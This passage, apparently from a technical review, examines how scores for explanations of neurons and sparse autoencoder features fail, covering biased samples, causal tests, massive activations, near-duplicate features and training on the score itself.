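Even with good examples, the statistic that summarizes the predictions can hide errors. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that fires on the three pets. Recall is again the share of activating pictures that a description covers, and precision the share of covered pictures that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is another name for the Jaccard index, here the overlap between the covered and the activating pictures. The last column adds balanced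 accuracy:

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a feature that fires on pets, recall scores the description "animal" as highly as "pet", and precision does the same for "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues propose two sanity checks for such errors. The missing labels test deletes half of the correct concept's labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds labels where the concept is absent, which imitates one that is too broad. A sound statistic should drop in both tests. Of the 18 they examined, only Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. AUROC failed, which is a problem because many studies of SAE features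 report it.

Balanced accuracy looks fine in the table, but only because half of the pictures activate the neuron. For rare features, it hardly penalizes a description that is too broad, as "days of the week" showed earlier. With 9,994 landscapes added, the balanced accuracy of "animal" rises from 0.5 to 0.9998, while its IoU is still 0.5. (For a scorer that only answers yes or no, AUROC and balanced accuracy are the same number.)

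A sound statistic can also fail if the sample is biased. Simulation uses Pearson correlation, which passes both checks on a representative set of inputs. It fails on the usual mixture of top-activating and random texts because few random texts expose a description that is too broad, as with "the word stop". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", a test with five random texts misses the error 99.5% of the time.

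Huang and colleagues searched for errors in the descriptions of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed words that fitted each description, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them in a sentence. They also collected words on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 check whether they fitted the description. Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. One neuron that GPT-4 had described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. F1 correlated at −0.1 with the simulation score, but because the simulation scores ranged only from 0.8 to 1, the correlation would hide most of any real relationship.

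### Causal tests

A description can predict a neuron's activity perfectly even if the model doesn't use that activity. Huang and colleagues tested whether the model uses it by swapping activations between prompts. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. If the model uses certain neurons to represent the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make it write 2001.

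The researchers ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions tied them to a concept such as numbers, verbs or places, then swapped a growing share of the neurons in each ranking. Except for numbers, the effect was about the same as for randomly chosen neurons. Ranking neurons by how selectively they fired on the relevant words worked far better, so the right neurons existed but could not be found from the descriptions. The test may still be too strict for any single description, since the researchers found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the model's behaviour.

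Cho and colleagues found that removing a single-token SAE feature usually lowers the model's score for that token. But Delisle and Tan show that a large effect isn't enough to validate a feature. In the middle layers of many models, a few extreme values, called massive activations, put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction from many combinations of features whose other components cancel. Removing one of these features breaks the cancellation and badly damages the model. On average, 47 of the 50 features that did the most damage had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

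In this case, description scores gave the better warning. For Pythia 1.4B, the 100 most damaging features had an average AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.77 for random features. A more specific causal test also exposed the problem. Delisle and Tan tried to make models switch between "is" and "are" by changing five of the 50 most damaging features. This never worked in GPT-2 or Pythia 1.4B. When they first excluded features aligned with the dominant direction, it worked 9% of the time in GPT-2 and 32% in Pythia 1.4B. A causal test should therefore check for the specific effect the description implies, not just for damage.

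### Near-duplicates and very rare features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the widest SAEs were 64 times as wide as the layer they were trained on, and each had a feature with a MonoSemanticity score of 1.00. The best score rose with width, which the paper presents as a sign that wider SAEs separate concepts better. As suggested earlier, these features may instead fire on a few near-duplicates. A score that rounds to 1.00 requires an average cosine of at least 0.995, which practically means copies of the same picture.

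The lowest scores in the same SAEs show that some features do fire on very few images. They range from −0.10 to −0.14, and an average cosine can be that low only if it covers few images. For n images with equal weights and average cosine c, the squared length of the sum of the embeddings is n + n(n − 1)c. That can't be negative, so

c ≥ −1/(n − 1)

A feature that scores −0.14 therefore fires on at most 8 images, and one that scores −0.10 fires on at most about 11. If the activations a are unequal, the bound applies to the effective number of images, (Σa)²/Σa². If some features fire on so few unrelated images, others presumably fire on two or three that happen to be similar.

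Pach and colleagues report that only 10 of 12,288 features in a narrower SAE fired on fewer than 16 images, but they counted over ImageNet's training set, which has about 1.28 million images. Their benchmark has activations for only 50,000 images, so a feature that fires on 50 training images would be expected to fire on about two of those. The best score also tends to rise with the number of features, because there are more chances of a lucky match. Average scores didn't rise in the same way. For one design at the last layer, the average fell from 0.23 to 0.13 as the SAE grew from 4 to 64 times the layer's width. The human comparison used only SAEs of the smaller size, so it provides no evidence about the perfect scores.

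None of this proves that the features scoring 1.00 are duplicates. Looking at their images would settle the question, and so would reporting the effective number of images beside each score.

Duplicates cause trouble in text as well. If half of a feature's examples are copies of one software licence, a random split puts copies on both sides, so the explainer has effectively already seen some of the test texts. Chen found a more direct overlap in EleutherAI's current code, which shows the explainer 10 of the 50 activating examples it later uses for testing.

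Duplication may be a minor problem for common features. Tian and colleagues found that only 3.7% of pairs of activating examples for the same feature shared a run of five or more tokens leading up to the active one. But their filter had already removed rare features, which are the most likely to depend on copies.

### Training on the score

If a score measures quality, training an SAE to increase it should produce better features. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) tests this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Foote represents each activating example by a "neuron embedding", which is the vector entering the feature multiplied entry by entry by the feature's input weights. The training penalty is the cosine distance between this embedding and a running average for the same feature, summed over all active features.

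| Measure | Standard SAE | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between a feature's examples | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Features active per image | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Drop in the network's accuracy (percentage points) | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Features that never fire | 23.8% | 3.7% |
| Test images that activate a typical feature | 7 | 32 |

The features became more uniform by the measure used in training, but the SAE became a worse account of the network. It also had fewer dead features, which is an improvement. From inspecting the features, Foote thinks they also became broader and tentatively calls them more interpretable. One example responds to strokes across the middle of the image and raises the probability of 9, 6 and 4. This feature may be useful, but it is hard to call it one clear concept.

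A feature can also reduce the distances that the penalty measures without changing what its examples have in common, because the embedding includes the feature's own weights. In the extreme case, the feature puts all its weight on one entry of the input. Every embedding then has a single nonzero entry, and any two with the same sign have a cosine similarity of 1, however different the images are. The published measures can't show whether training moved features toward this case.

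A trained scorer can similarly learn a shortcut. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's windows to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 when trained with descriptions and 0.438 when trained without them. On text cut at random offsets, the version with descriptions fell to 0.193, because it had mostly learned where activations tend to be in the window.

Delisle and Tan's correction is a useful contrast because they didn't train on any interpretability score. They removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. For Pythia 1.4B, the AUROC of the most damaging features rose from 0.55 to 0.73 on random texts and from 0.48 to 0.62 on near misses. More of these features recurred between runs, and reconstruction outside the dominant direction improved. Since several measures improved together and none was the training target, it is reasonable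 to believe that the top features got better. Random features scored about the same as before, so the correction didn't make the whole SAE more interpretable.

### Which tests each score has faced

| Score | Random network | Shortcuts in the examples | Near misses and new texts | Causal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | differs, but favours the random network if low is good | not tried | not tried | not tried |
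| Average cosine | mostly failed on token lists, not tried on SAE features | copies can earn a perfect score | not tried | SAE averages track the precision of interventions |
| Example embedding scoring | not tried | not tried | not tried | not tried |
| Simulation | passed in a one-layer model | failed on OpenAI's texts, passed on randomly cut ones | failed for neurons | failed for neurons, except for numbers |
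| Fuzzing | failed in larger models | failed | not tried | slight negative correlation with intervention scores |
| Detection | failed in larger models | no marks to exploit | weaker on near misses, mostly passed on new texts | no consistent link with damage |
| Purity | not tried | not tried | low for many neurons with high simulation scores | not tried |
| Intruder detection | not tried | not tried | not tried | not tried |
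| Direct ratings | not tried | not tried | not tried | not tried |

"Not tried" means no published test seems to exist. The explanation scores have the most failures partly because they have been tested the most. Purity at least uses average precision, which estimates the area under the precision-recall curve. That area is one of the statistics that passed both sanity checks.

The most useful missing experiment is probably to run intruder detection and example embedding scoring on SAEs from randomized networks. Both methods should do badly at distinguishing these SAEs from SAEs from trained networks. In an intruder round for the "Stark" feature, four passages would have "Stark" marked and the fifth would have some arbitrary word marked, so any competent judge would find the intruder. With 100 rounds for each of 100 features, the intruder test would take 10,000 short questions per SAE.
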